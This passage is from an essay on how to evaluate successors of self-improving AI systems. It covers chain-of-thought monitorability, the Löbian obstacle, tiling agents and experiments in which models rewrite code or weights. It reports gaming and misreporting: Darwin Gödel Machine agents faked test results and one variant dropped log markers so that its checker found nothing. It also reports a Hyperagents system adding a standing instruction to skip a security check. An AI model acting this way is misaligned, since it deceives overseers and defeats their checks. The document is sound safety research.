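A later study suggests that architecture can have this effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without text. So does lower perplexity, which means better prediction of the next token. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains of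 thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The Russian business site Инк adds that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping monitors.

The September and November findings are compatible. Monitorability would probably have declined without looping, as Pachocki said, and looping may still speed up the decline. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evidence that models that predict text better can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. If so, developers are making reasoning harder to read by pursuing their most ordinary goal, better text prediction, even when they don't change the architecture.

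### How far readable reasoning depends on design

AlphaZero chooses its moves without producing any text, so machine reasoning doesn't have to be readable. Language models' reasoning became readable because they had too few layers to solve hard problems without writing out intermediate steps, had learned to write from people, and had little incentive to disguise what they wrote. Only the first of these reasons comes from their architecture, and even that depends on how much a network has learned to do in a single pass through its layers.

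A looped design doesn't always make a model write less. GLM-5.4, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in November 2026, openly runs a block of 28 layers twice. According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, the model tends to reason and check itself at such length that it sometimes delays its work. The second pass has clearly not made written reasoning unnecessary for this model, though long reasoning can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

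Developers can also train a model to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output. This improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. However, a chain of thought could earn a high reward by merely stating the answer in advance, without showing how the model reached it.

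Readable reasoning may also take more computing power. Инк reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A company can decide to accept this, but a system that redesigns itself to get the best results from a fixed amount of computing power would have a reason to stop writing out its reasoning. Thompson's program scored circuits only on their output and produced a layout that nobody could fully explain. A system that scored its successors only on their answers might lose readable reasoning in the same way.

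An evaluator could guard against this by testing each successor with and without written reasoning. If it solves the same problems about as well without writing out its reasoning, she has little reason to think that the written reasoning shows how it solved them.

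## Approving a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

Reading a successor's reasoning can show an evaluator how it handled past problems, but she also has to decide whether to trust it with new ones. If it is more capable than she is, she usually can't predict what it will do. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

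Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves she predicted, so a weaker player can't predict them all. She can still predict some. A club player can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen, but if she could predict every move, she would be a grandmaster too. This limit doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because people already know how to play it perfectly and a cleverer player can't do better.

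### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not have beaten him themselves, and they didn't know which moves it would make. But as Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection*, they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and do so effectively.

Such a belief is different from a forecast of the moves. Suppose an observer has no idea how Deep Blue will open, so she gives each of the 20 legal first moves a probability of 5%, and she makes similar forecasts on later turns. A second machine picks its moves at random, using exactly her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is then the same for both machines, yet she should expect Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose, because she knows how Deep Blue's moves are related to the result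 of the game. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought very unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason she missed, whereas the same move by the random machine is probably a blunder.

The programmers could know this because they had an exact definition of winning and had written the search themselves. They had also chosen how the program scored unfinished positions, so they could check that higher scores went with better chances of winning. In Marr's terms, they understood the task and the algorithm. Dennett's chess player, who expects the machine to find the strongest move, has to assume that it is rational, but the programmers had grounds for that assumption.

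If the developers of a hand-coded game program had accidentally reversed the sign of its scores, its search would have looked for the worst moves just as skilfully. They could have found the error by reading the code. A trained network has no line of code to check for this error, because nobody wrote down its goal. AlphaZero falls between the two. Its developers wrote the search and rewarded winning, but training produced the network that evaluates positions.

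Premise 4, that evaluating a system requires understanding it, is therefore easier to satisfy than it may appear. Deep Blue's programmers needed to understand it, but they didn't need to predict its moves or think as it did. However, they had designed it to be understood this way, and a system that redesigns itself may not keep its search and its goal in separate, readable places.

### Working out the moves by hand

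A reader of the Arbital article objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, and the article specifies that the prediction is "without machine aid". But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who examined one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 68,000 years to predict one move. She would also be running Deep Blue by hand, much as people who worked out a language model's next token on paper would be running the model.

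Even with a much faster calculation, she couldn't approve the machine by inspecting its moves, because they depend on the opponent's. If the opponent has 25 legal replies each time, there are nearly four trillion possible sequences of nine replies, and Deep Blue might make a different tenth move after each one. Outside chess, nobody can list all the possible responses to a machine's actions.

The same difficulty arises when one AI system approves another. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that a parent agent can't approve its successor by checking what it would do in every situation, because a successor whose actions the parent already knew would not be any smarter. They contrast a military drone, which engineers might verify against certain rules of engagement, with an AI general that must run a whole war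 and is expected to think of things its makers did not.

Reasoning about a smarter system without working out its exact actions is called Vingean reflection. People do something like it with their own thoughts. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what she will think of, but she wouldn't bother if she expected to spend that minute trying to lose.

In practice, whoever approves a successor needs a general statement, such as "whatever action it takes will be safe". The statement can refer to the successor's actions, observations and internal states only through quantifiers, which are words such as "every" or "some". One way to establish such a statement for infinitely many cases is to prove it.

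### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a system that approves its own changes by proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with four parts:

- a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program;
- a utility function, which assigns a number to the machine's prospects, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life;
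- a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the machine's own initial program, what is known about the environment, the costs and rewards, and the rules of probability;
- a proof searcher, which tries out short programs that propose rewrites and generate proofs about them.

The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved a statement of the form

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(don't switch at time *t*),

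where *u* is the expected utility. It then checks that there is still time to act before *t* and hands control to the rewrite, which can replace almost anything, including the proof searcher. The proof searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, an observation of the machine's own state, or a step that follows from earlier ones, so it can't slip in a false step. A variant of the machine accepts any rewrite that provably does no harm.

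Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. This is because the machine compares switching now with continuing to search, which includes the value of anything it might discover later. Suppose a machine has 100 years left and earns one unit of reward a year. It could spend ten years building better hardware, earning nothing, and then earn two units a year for 90 years, for a total of 180 units instead of 100. But suppose it can rebuild only once, and another year of searching would produce a design that also takes ten years to build but triples its earnings. Waiting would then give 1 + 89 × 3 = 268 units, so the machine can't prove that it should switch now, provided its axioms are true.

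The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written in the machine's formal language and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a rewrite is good in reality, because consistent axioms can still be false. For example, one axiom might say that a battery lasts ten hours when it really lasts eight. This might not contradict any other axiom, yet still lead the machine to prove that a disastrous rewrite was an improvement.

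The utility function can also be wrong. Schmidhuber says that the machine can change it only if the change is provably better according to the old one, so the machine would tend to keep its designers' original mistakes. He also describes environments that reward nothing except repeating one simple action as fast as possible. A Gödel machine in such an environment might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this would be optimal under its utility function even if its designers disapproved.

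A useful rewrite may also have no proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to the machine's axioms too, and a machine with limited time will miss many proofs. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks humans could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. This is hard to accept, since engineers often adopt unproved improvements that work well in tests. His point that some proofs should be easy is more convincing. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating its exact value.

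Finding the proofs could take a very long time. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to their probability. This probability falls steeply with length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the search may take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine later replaced proofs with tests.

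Rewrites that will go on to rewrite themselves pose a more fundamental difficulty. Schmidhuber emphasises that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later changes it leads to. But if the new version will act on its own proofs, the old version has to show that doing so will turn out well. His theorem establishes what follows if the machine finds such an argument, but doesn't guarantee that it can find one.

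### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a parent agent reasons in a formal theory, T, which is a set of axioms and rules strong enough to describe its own proofs. It wants to build a successor that also relies on T. The parent then runs into a problem known as the Löbian obstacle:

1. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. The parent doesn't know which actions these will be. For every action *a* that it can't rule out in advance, it therefore needs to know that if T proves *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.
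3. The parent reasons in T, so T itself has to prove the statement "if T proves *a* is safe, then *a* is safe".
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever T proves "if T proves *p*, then *p*", T also proves *p*.
5. T therefore proves that *a* is safe, for every such action.

The parent can approve the successor only if T already proves that every action the successor might take is safe, which makes the successor's own safety check useless. If even one of those actions is dangerous and T proves only truths, the parent can't approve the successor.

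The result is surprising because "if T proves *p*, then *p*" sounds so obvious. To see why it is such a strong claim, let *p* be "opening the floodgates is safe", and suppose T proves that if T proves *p*, then *p*. Logicians know how to construct a sentence, C, that is equivalent to "if T proves C, then *p*". The argument then goes as follows:

- If T proves C, T can also prove that it proves C, because it can describe the steps of the proof and check them. Combining this with C gives *p*. T can carry out this argument about itself, so T proves that if T proves C, then T proves *p*.
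- We assumed that T proves "if T proves *p*, then *p*". Putting the two together, T proves that if T proves C, then *p*.
- But this is just what C states, so T has proved C. It can now prove that it has proved C, and *p* follows.

T has now proved that opening the floodgates is safe, although nothing in the argument had anything to do with floodgates.

The parent has the same trouble with its own reasoning. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) notes that a machine considering a change to its code would want to be sure that everything it proves afterwards will be true, but it can't even affirm this about what it proves now. In a post read aloud on the podcast *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* (2025), James Payor describes a program that accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. The program can't prove this about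 itself, so it would reject an exact copy.

### Successors with weaker theories

The parent could avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. We can build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂, because T₃ has the axiom that whatever T₂ proves is true.

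But the successor, reasoning in T₂, can approve only a successor that uses T₁, which can approve only one that uses T₀. An agent that reasons in T₀ can't approve any successor that acts on proofs in T₀. Starting with a higher theory only postpones the problem. If a system began with T₁₀₀₀ and replaced itself every day, it would run out of theories in less than three years.

By then the successors might be faster and better at everything else, but each would be unable to prove some things that its parent could. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T₀ can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A successor with a stronger theory than T would be even harder to approve, because its theory would prove everything that T does and more.

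The usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, come close to proving their own consistency. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, so this doesn't prove that ZFC as a whole is consistent. A parent that used all of ZFC could build a successor that used a very large finite part of it, but the successor would still be weaker.

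### Ways round the obstacle

Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. It becomes an assistant that searches for proofs, and the first agent decides about one proposed action at a time. The first agent then doesn't have to affirm in advance that every judgement the assistant might make is correct. If the assistant provides a complete proof, the first agent can check it line by line. For a system that modifies itself, Weaver says this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits. The drawback is that the first agent has to approve everything, so it may slow down a much faster assistant.

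Researchers have also looked for agents that can approve successors like themselves without any such restriction. These are called tiling agents because, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, an agent that builds a similar agent, which builds another, resembles a repeating pattern of tiles. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski (2024) defines the aim more exactly. A set of properties tiles if, when both the predecessor and the successor have them, any self-modification is guaranteed to preserve them. He considers safety constraints that don't tile a bad sign, because a system that would remove its constraints if it could is effectively fighting its developers.

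The early results, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as partial solutions, are mostly about toy agents that reason by formal proof. Payor's program can trust itself again after a small change to its test for accepting a successor, and he thinks the idea may be relevant to a general answer.

Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on self-referring sentences and on three rules. Applied to beliefs instead of proofs, the rules require an agent to believe *q* if it believes both *p* and "if *p* then *q*", to believe that it has the beliefs it has, and to believe everything the logic proves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referring sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid this and still model human-like knowledge and belief reasonably well. A parent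 that used one of them would no longer contradict itself, but it would still need evidence that its successor was safe.

Demski now prefers to replace proof with probability. A parent that requires proof needs its successor to be right every time, but a parent that reasons with probabilities might only need the successor to be right about 99% of the time when the successor is 99% confident. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recount in *Understanding Trust*, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents tile.

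Probability does not remove every paradox. Consider the sentence "this reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the reasoner gives it 40% and knows exactly what probabilities it gives, it can see that the sentence is true. It should then raise the probability to 100%, but that would make the sentence false. One remedy is to let the reasoner know its own probabilities only approximately. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the obstacles in formal logic had reappeared in early probabilistic logics, so whether probability helps depends on how the logic is designed.

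Another tool, called a reflective oracle, lets an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. This makes it possible to describe probabilistic agents that have beliefs about themselves and others like them. Demski points out that it also avoids the problem of trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted, because an agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything that successor will do. No real computer can look ahead in this way.

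Logical induction is more realistic. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices have to become good enough that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a kind of self-trust. If P₁ is the method's probability now and P₂ is its probability at some later time, then, roughly and in the long run,

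P₁(*p*, given that P₂(*p*) is at least 0.9) ≥ 0.9.

Suppose an agent's later self will be 90% sure of each of ten statements. The agent now expects about nine of them to be true. It doesn't claim that any particular one is true, so it never has to prove "if my later self believes *p*, then *p*", and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But an agent also has to choose actions, and correct beliefs don't guarantee that its successor will choose well. Demski mentions a tiling result for agents based on logical induction, but describes it as limited.

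*Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which, roughly, an agent follows the plan that looked best from its original point of view instead of reconsidering as it learns more. Such an agent has less reason to replace itself, since it doesn't later disagree with its plan. The results treat self-modification as a special kind of action that has known effects and always works.

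This is a strong assumption, and Demski has since relaxed it. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (Demski, 2026) describes a second paper in which the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This seems more realistic, since a robot can damage its computer by falling down the stairs, and a routine software update can change more than anyone intended. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

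In 2024 he wrote that tiling results were still very theoretical and that he knew of nobody else still working on them. He has lost interest in getting around Löb's theorem itself. He thinks trying to prove that every action is safe is a worse approach than proving that the system as a whole has certain safety properties and keeps them, and then checking what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

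In a comment on Demski's post, a reader asks whether it would be easier to keep the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become more powerful. Nobody would then have to approve a new learning algorithm. Demski replies that if people don't understand the algorithm, they can't rule out that it will produce agents inside it with their own views about self-improvement. This objection is serious for trained networks, because their learned goals can change while the code that developers wrote stays fixed.

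### Whether the obstacle applies to people

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove, but a human evaluator can rely on assumptions that T can't prove. Most mathematicians believe that whatever ordinary arithmetic proves is true, even though arithmetic can't prove this about itself. An evaluator who shares this belief can approve a successor that acts on arithmetical proofs, which puts her in the same position as a parent that reasons in T₁. If somebody wrote down all her assumptions as a formal theory, Löb's theorem would limit that theory too, but this would matter only if the successor relied on a theory at least as strong.

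People also break all three rules the theorem depends on. They often fail to notice what follows from their beliefs, they hold beliefs they are unaware of, and nobody believes every theorem of logic. This offers little reassurance, because it means only that people escape the obstacle by reasoning badly. It is more reassuring that people don't expect to be right every time. A careful mathematician can trust her published proofs while expecting one or two to contain mistakes.

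*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a more systematic version of this kind of reasoning, in which a procedure estimates a quantity from whatever arguments are available and revises the estimate when it receives better ones. For example, an engineer might estimate the chance that two pumps both fail by multiplying their failure rates, then revise the estimate if she learns of a reason to think the failures are connected. A procedure that trusted itself would change its estimate on learning that a good argument existed, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, although nobody yet knows exactly how such a procedure would work.

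Schmidhuber asks whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines and answers that we don't know, but "they better be". If he means that people should accept a change only when they have good reason to expect an improvement, the advice is sensible, and evaluators can follow it without proving anything.

Without proof, the chance of at least one mistake grows with each approval in a chain. If each approval has a 99% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that 100 successive approvals are all right is only about 37%. It rises to 99% if each approval is 99.99% reliable, but an evaluator would need a great deal of experience to know that her judgement was that good. Soares and Fallenstein give a different reason for wanting proof. They thought that dangerous self-modifications might need something close to the formal methods people often use for autopilot software,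 because so much is at stake when agents build systems smarter than themselves.

Human evaluators may also not give most of the approvals themselves. If they approve the first system and it approves the rest, they need to know that it will keep applying their standard. If it applies the standard by proof, the Löbian obstacle is relevant again. Tiling results could help, but people don't know their own values exactly, and Demski expects the next results to be mainly about AI systems approving other AI systems whose values are exactly specified.

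*Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, describes Demski's current project on trust between people and AI. The project models the progress of human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and aims to find out when one should trust the other. If human inquiry is enough like a logical inductor for the model to apply, an evaluator could learn from the answer what sort of evidence could justify trusting a system whose conclusions she can't reach herself.

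## How systems that rewrite themselves are tested

The original Gödel machine would prove that a change is good before making it. Today's self-modifying systems make the change first and then test whether it raises a score. They can be used to test premise 3, that an AI that redesigns itself moves away from any architecture it shares with humans. They also show how much an evaluator can learn by measuring a successor's performance without understanding how the successor works.

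### Propose, run, evaluate, keep

Most of these systems repeat the same four steps. A language model proposes a change, a program runs the changed version on some tasks, an evaluator scores the results, and the system keeps the change if the score is good enough. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe nearly the same cycle but add a first step in which the system works out what went wrong. They call the process recursive only if the system can also revise the mechanism that governs later changes.

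The systems differ most in what they are allowed to change, and this makes a large difference to how much people can explain.

### Rewriting code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model whose weights never change and Python code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests a new feature, and the agent writes it into its own code. A new version that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because poor versions sometimes have good descendants.

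The best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One change behind these gains let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Another made it write several solutions and choose the best. Human programmers had thought of both ideas before, so people can explain what changed and roughly why it helped, but they still can't explain how the language model uses its new tools.

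The researchers also describe a variant that raised its score without solving the problem. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests on their code when they had only written text that looked like test results. The researchers asked the system to reduce this and scored it with a checker that relied on special markers in the agent's log. One variant stopped writing the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone, and got a perfect score because the checker had nothing to detect. From its score alone, this variant would have looked like a complete success, but the researchers could find the trick because they could read the code.

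AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same year, applies the loop mainly to programs other than itself. A user supplies a program and a way to score it, and Google's Gemini models propose edits. Some of the results feed back into AlphaEvolve's own development. It made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by about 1%.

AlphaEvolve produces ordinary code, so people can read the result even if they would not have thought of it. One such program is a short formula that decides where to run jobs in Google's data centres, and it recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could debug it and predict what it would do. They can see exactly what the formula computes, but their evidence that it works well is still the measured saving.

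AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier general method. Anyone with enough patience can check this by multiplying out the formulas, but the check doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

### Editing another model's weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could directly edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, without the usual training. Qwen tended to repeat itself on mathematics problems until it ran out of space. It reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 85 of 96 trial answers.

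The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that Astra could read and change the weights in Python and run the small model up to 50 times on practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers were adding to the model's internal state, and weakened the pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers cut off at the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

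People can explain this change fairly well. The researchers know which pattern Astra weakened, and they tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely repeats itself. Gemma's score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most, as we would expect if Astra had removed an obstacle from Qwen without teaching it any mathematics. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, agree with this interpretation and cite a critic who found that the gain shrinks sharply under different token sampling settings. The sixfold rise in the mathematics score is therefore an accurate measurement, but it gives a misleading picture of what changed.

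The Hindustan Times points out that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra, so editing them is far from a model understanding itself. It also quotes the AI researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks Astra probably learned the method from earlier experiments in which people edited networks.

The MIT researchers also had Astra write complete networks from scratch. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, replicated this and examined the results. One of Astra's networks plays the video game *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas normal training would make nearly all of them nonzero. Two language models separately translated the network into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. They also showed that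 the network works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, but ignores the bricks.

So a network designed by an AI can be much easier to understand than one produced by training. But Astra seems to start with a program and translate it into weights, which works only if there is a suitable program. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, Astra's attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and a trained network of the same size gets 96.7%. On tasks like this, a system would have to give up some readability to get the best score.

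Larger models are harder to edit. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks. The models could read small networks and write simple game-playing ones, but could not yet reliably patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the best edits matched ordinary training while changing only a few thousand weights. The study concludes that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy". However, the edits worked on reworded questions only if the editing model knew the test would use those wordings. An evaluator who published her test questions could therefore get an edit that worked only on those questions.

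### A model that edits its own weights

In the MIT experiment, one model edited another. Later the same month, the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of Illinois, reported that a model with 27 billion weights had improved itself. The model, from the Qwen3.5 family, received its own graded answers to practice math problems. It could read and change its weights in Python, inspect its internal states, and run itself 20 times. The researchers blocked every form of ordinary training.

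Before accepting a change, the model could compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random choices. In one session, it noticed that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It took the average internal state at layer 8 for 20 finished answers and for 20 unfinished ones, and calculated the direction from one average to the other. If *u* is that direction, with length 1, and *W* is one of the tables of weights through which the layer produces its output, the edit was

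*W* → *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*.

This reduces the layer's output along that direction by 5%. On 490 problems new to the model, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The researchers then added a test on reserved problems that the model couldn't inspect, after which it could submit or withdraw its edit. In eight sessions with this test, it withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best one raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 6.6 percentage points. It added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every layer of a certain type. This setting affects how quickly the layer's running summary of earlier text fades. A model that forgets its last few sentences sooner may be less likely to repeat them, which would explain why fewer answers ran out of tokens. But this is only a plausible guess, because other explanations also fit the fall in unfinished answers. People can describe the edit simply and measure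 its effect precisely, but they can't yet explain why it works.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, a sceptical 2026 study, warns that a model might find a useful edit by searching rather than understanding. Searching and understanding both seem to have played a part here. The model's first edits, to late layers, made it worse. It then tried a small edit at layer 8 to see whether that would help, and explained the edit only after its tests had gone well. But it had measured the direction in its own internal states, whereas smaller models in the same family mostly added random noise to their weights.

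A poor evaluator led one of the smaller models, with 9 billion weights, to submit an edit that reduced its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. The model had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show that it was losing the ability to solve others.

In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight table in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, and the damaged copy solved no problems. The original model had to repair the copy and was told only that some values were corrupted. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in one table, while no weight in the other tables it measured exceeded 162.3 times. It then reduced unusually large weights in that table and 19 others. The copy's accuracy rose to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model.

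The researchers knew the cause of the damage, so they could separate the useful part of the repair from the rest. When they applied only the change to the corrupted table, accuracy rose to 55%. The other 19 changes had therefore lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The model's tests did not reveal this because they compared the repaired copy with one that solved nothing, which made a flawed repair look excellent. An evaluator who had only the final score would have approved all 20 changes.

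Fan and colleagues say that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaced the previous one, so each session was a new attempt at a first improvement. The result shows that a model can improve itself, but not that an improved model is better at making the next improvement.

### Redesigning a network during training

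The company doubleAI claims to have changed the architecture of a neural network, which none of the changes so far affected. According to *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, which surveys related work, doubleAI uses coding agents to insert Python code into a network during training. It can also attach a program to a finished network, without changing the weights, to monitor the network's internal activity and undo steps when necessary.

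The results are the company's own claim, so they deserve more caution than the replicated MIT experiments. People can read an inserted piece of code, but that explains only part of the change, because the surrounding weights keep adjusting during training and may come to use the code's output in a way nobody planned. Zhong and colleagues' two addition networks, the Clock and the Pizza, differed in only one component but learned different methods. Researchers could measure the effect of inserted code by training the same network with and without it, but they would have to study the weights to explain that effect.

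Premise 3 doesn't describe these systems very well. They started with language models, whose architecture was never human, and most of their changes were in code that people can read or in a few weights that people can locate. This is probably because language models, which learned to program from people, proposed the changes. Thompson's evolved circuit came from random changes scored only on their results, and it was far harder to explain. Premise 3 could still be true of future systems, especially if they stop relying on human ideas about how to write a program. The loss of readable reasoning in recent models suggests that this can happen without anyone intending it.

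### Checks that stop being valid

Even a readable change can invalidate earlier tests. Suppose an evaluator has confirmed that a system asks permission before deleting files, and the system then gets a faster tool for managing them. If the old tool made the request for permission, the updated system may delete files without asking, even though nobody changed its instructions. Pu and colleagues warn that the problem is worse when a system changes how it improves itself, because this can also invalidate the checks on every later change.

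Roesner and Kohno tested Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. They gave it some contaminated tasks that were easier to complete by ignoring a security check on websites. The first agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks outside the contaminated set, and kept doing so even after the system had evolved further on clean tasks.

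A clean test after the contaminated one was not enough, because it rewarded the system for finishing the task but not for removing the instruction. An evaluator would have had to test specifically for the security check or read the instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helps here because it records which version introduced each change.

A change to the weights is harder to read, but another AI system might help. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to find deliberately corrupted models using only their weights, without running any code. In all ten attempts, it identified a small language model corrupted during training, and in seven of ten it identified one corrupted by extra training afterwards. But it never described the harmful behaviour or found what triggered it. At this stage, an evaluator could use the method to choose which successor to examine, but would still not know what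 to look for.

### When the evaluator is part of the system

A change to the evaluator can make a system look better without improving it. The variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that stopped writing markers removed what the checker needed, though it did not edit the checker. A system that can edit its own tests could raise its score more directly by deleting the hardest question.

A model acting as the judge can also become too lenient without anyone trying to cheat. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which a model judged its own answers and learned from the results. The judge accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on a hidden test did not improve. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so switching to one of them would not have solved the problem.

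Chen, Zhu and Zheng show how a shared weakness affects an outside check. Suppose the judge used during improvement gives an average bonus *b* to answers with some irrelevant feature, such as length. Let λ be the fraction of this bonus that the outside judge also gives. If the outside judge's other errors average out, it overstates the true gain by

λ × (*b* at the end − *b* at the start).

For instance, if answers get longer and the average bonus for length rises from 2 points to 12, the scores from an outside judge that shares 60% of the bias will overstate the improvement by 6 points. New test questions don't help, because the answers to those are longer too. An evaluator needs a standard that doesn't share the bias, such as a program that checks the answer or a panel of experts.

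The simplest protection, which most researchers now use, is to prevent the system from modifying its evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the results. Very few systems both work without human review and modify their own evaluators. Chen, Wang and Qu regard the evaluator as the common bottleneck because every improvement loop depends on its signal. But as a system improves, it may learn to do things that a fixed evaluator's tests don't cover, and somebody will have to decide when to update them.

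### Small errors over many changes

The more harmful changes a test has to judge, the more likely it is to accept at least one. Suppose a test misses 5% of harmful changes and the system proposes 20 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of accepting at least one is about 64%. To lower that to 5%, the test could miss only about one harmful change in 390.

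How soon this happens depends on how common harmful changes are. If one proposal in ten is harmful, a system will produce 20 harmful ones in about 200 proposals. That is a lot for a team of engineers to review in detail, but not for an automated loop.

The misses may not be independent. If a test can't detect a certain kind of harm, it will accept every change that causes that harm. A system that sees its test results may also learn which changes get through. The 5% rate was measured on changes that nobody had selected to pass the test, so 64% would then be too low.

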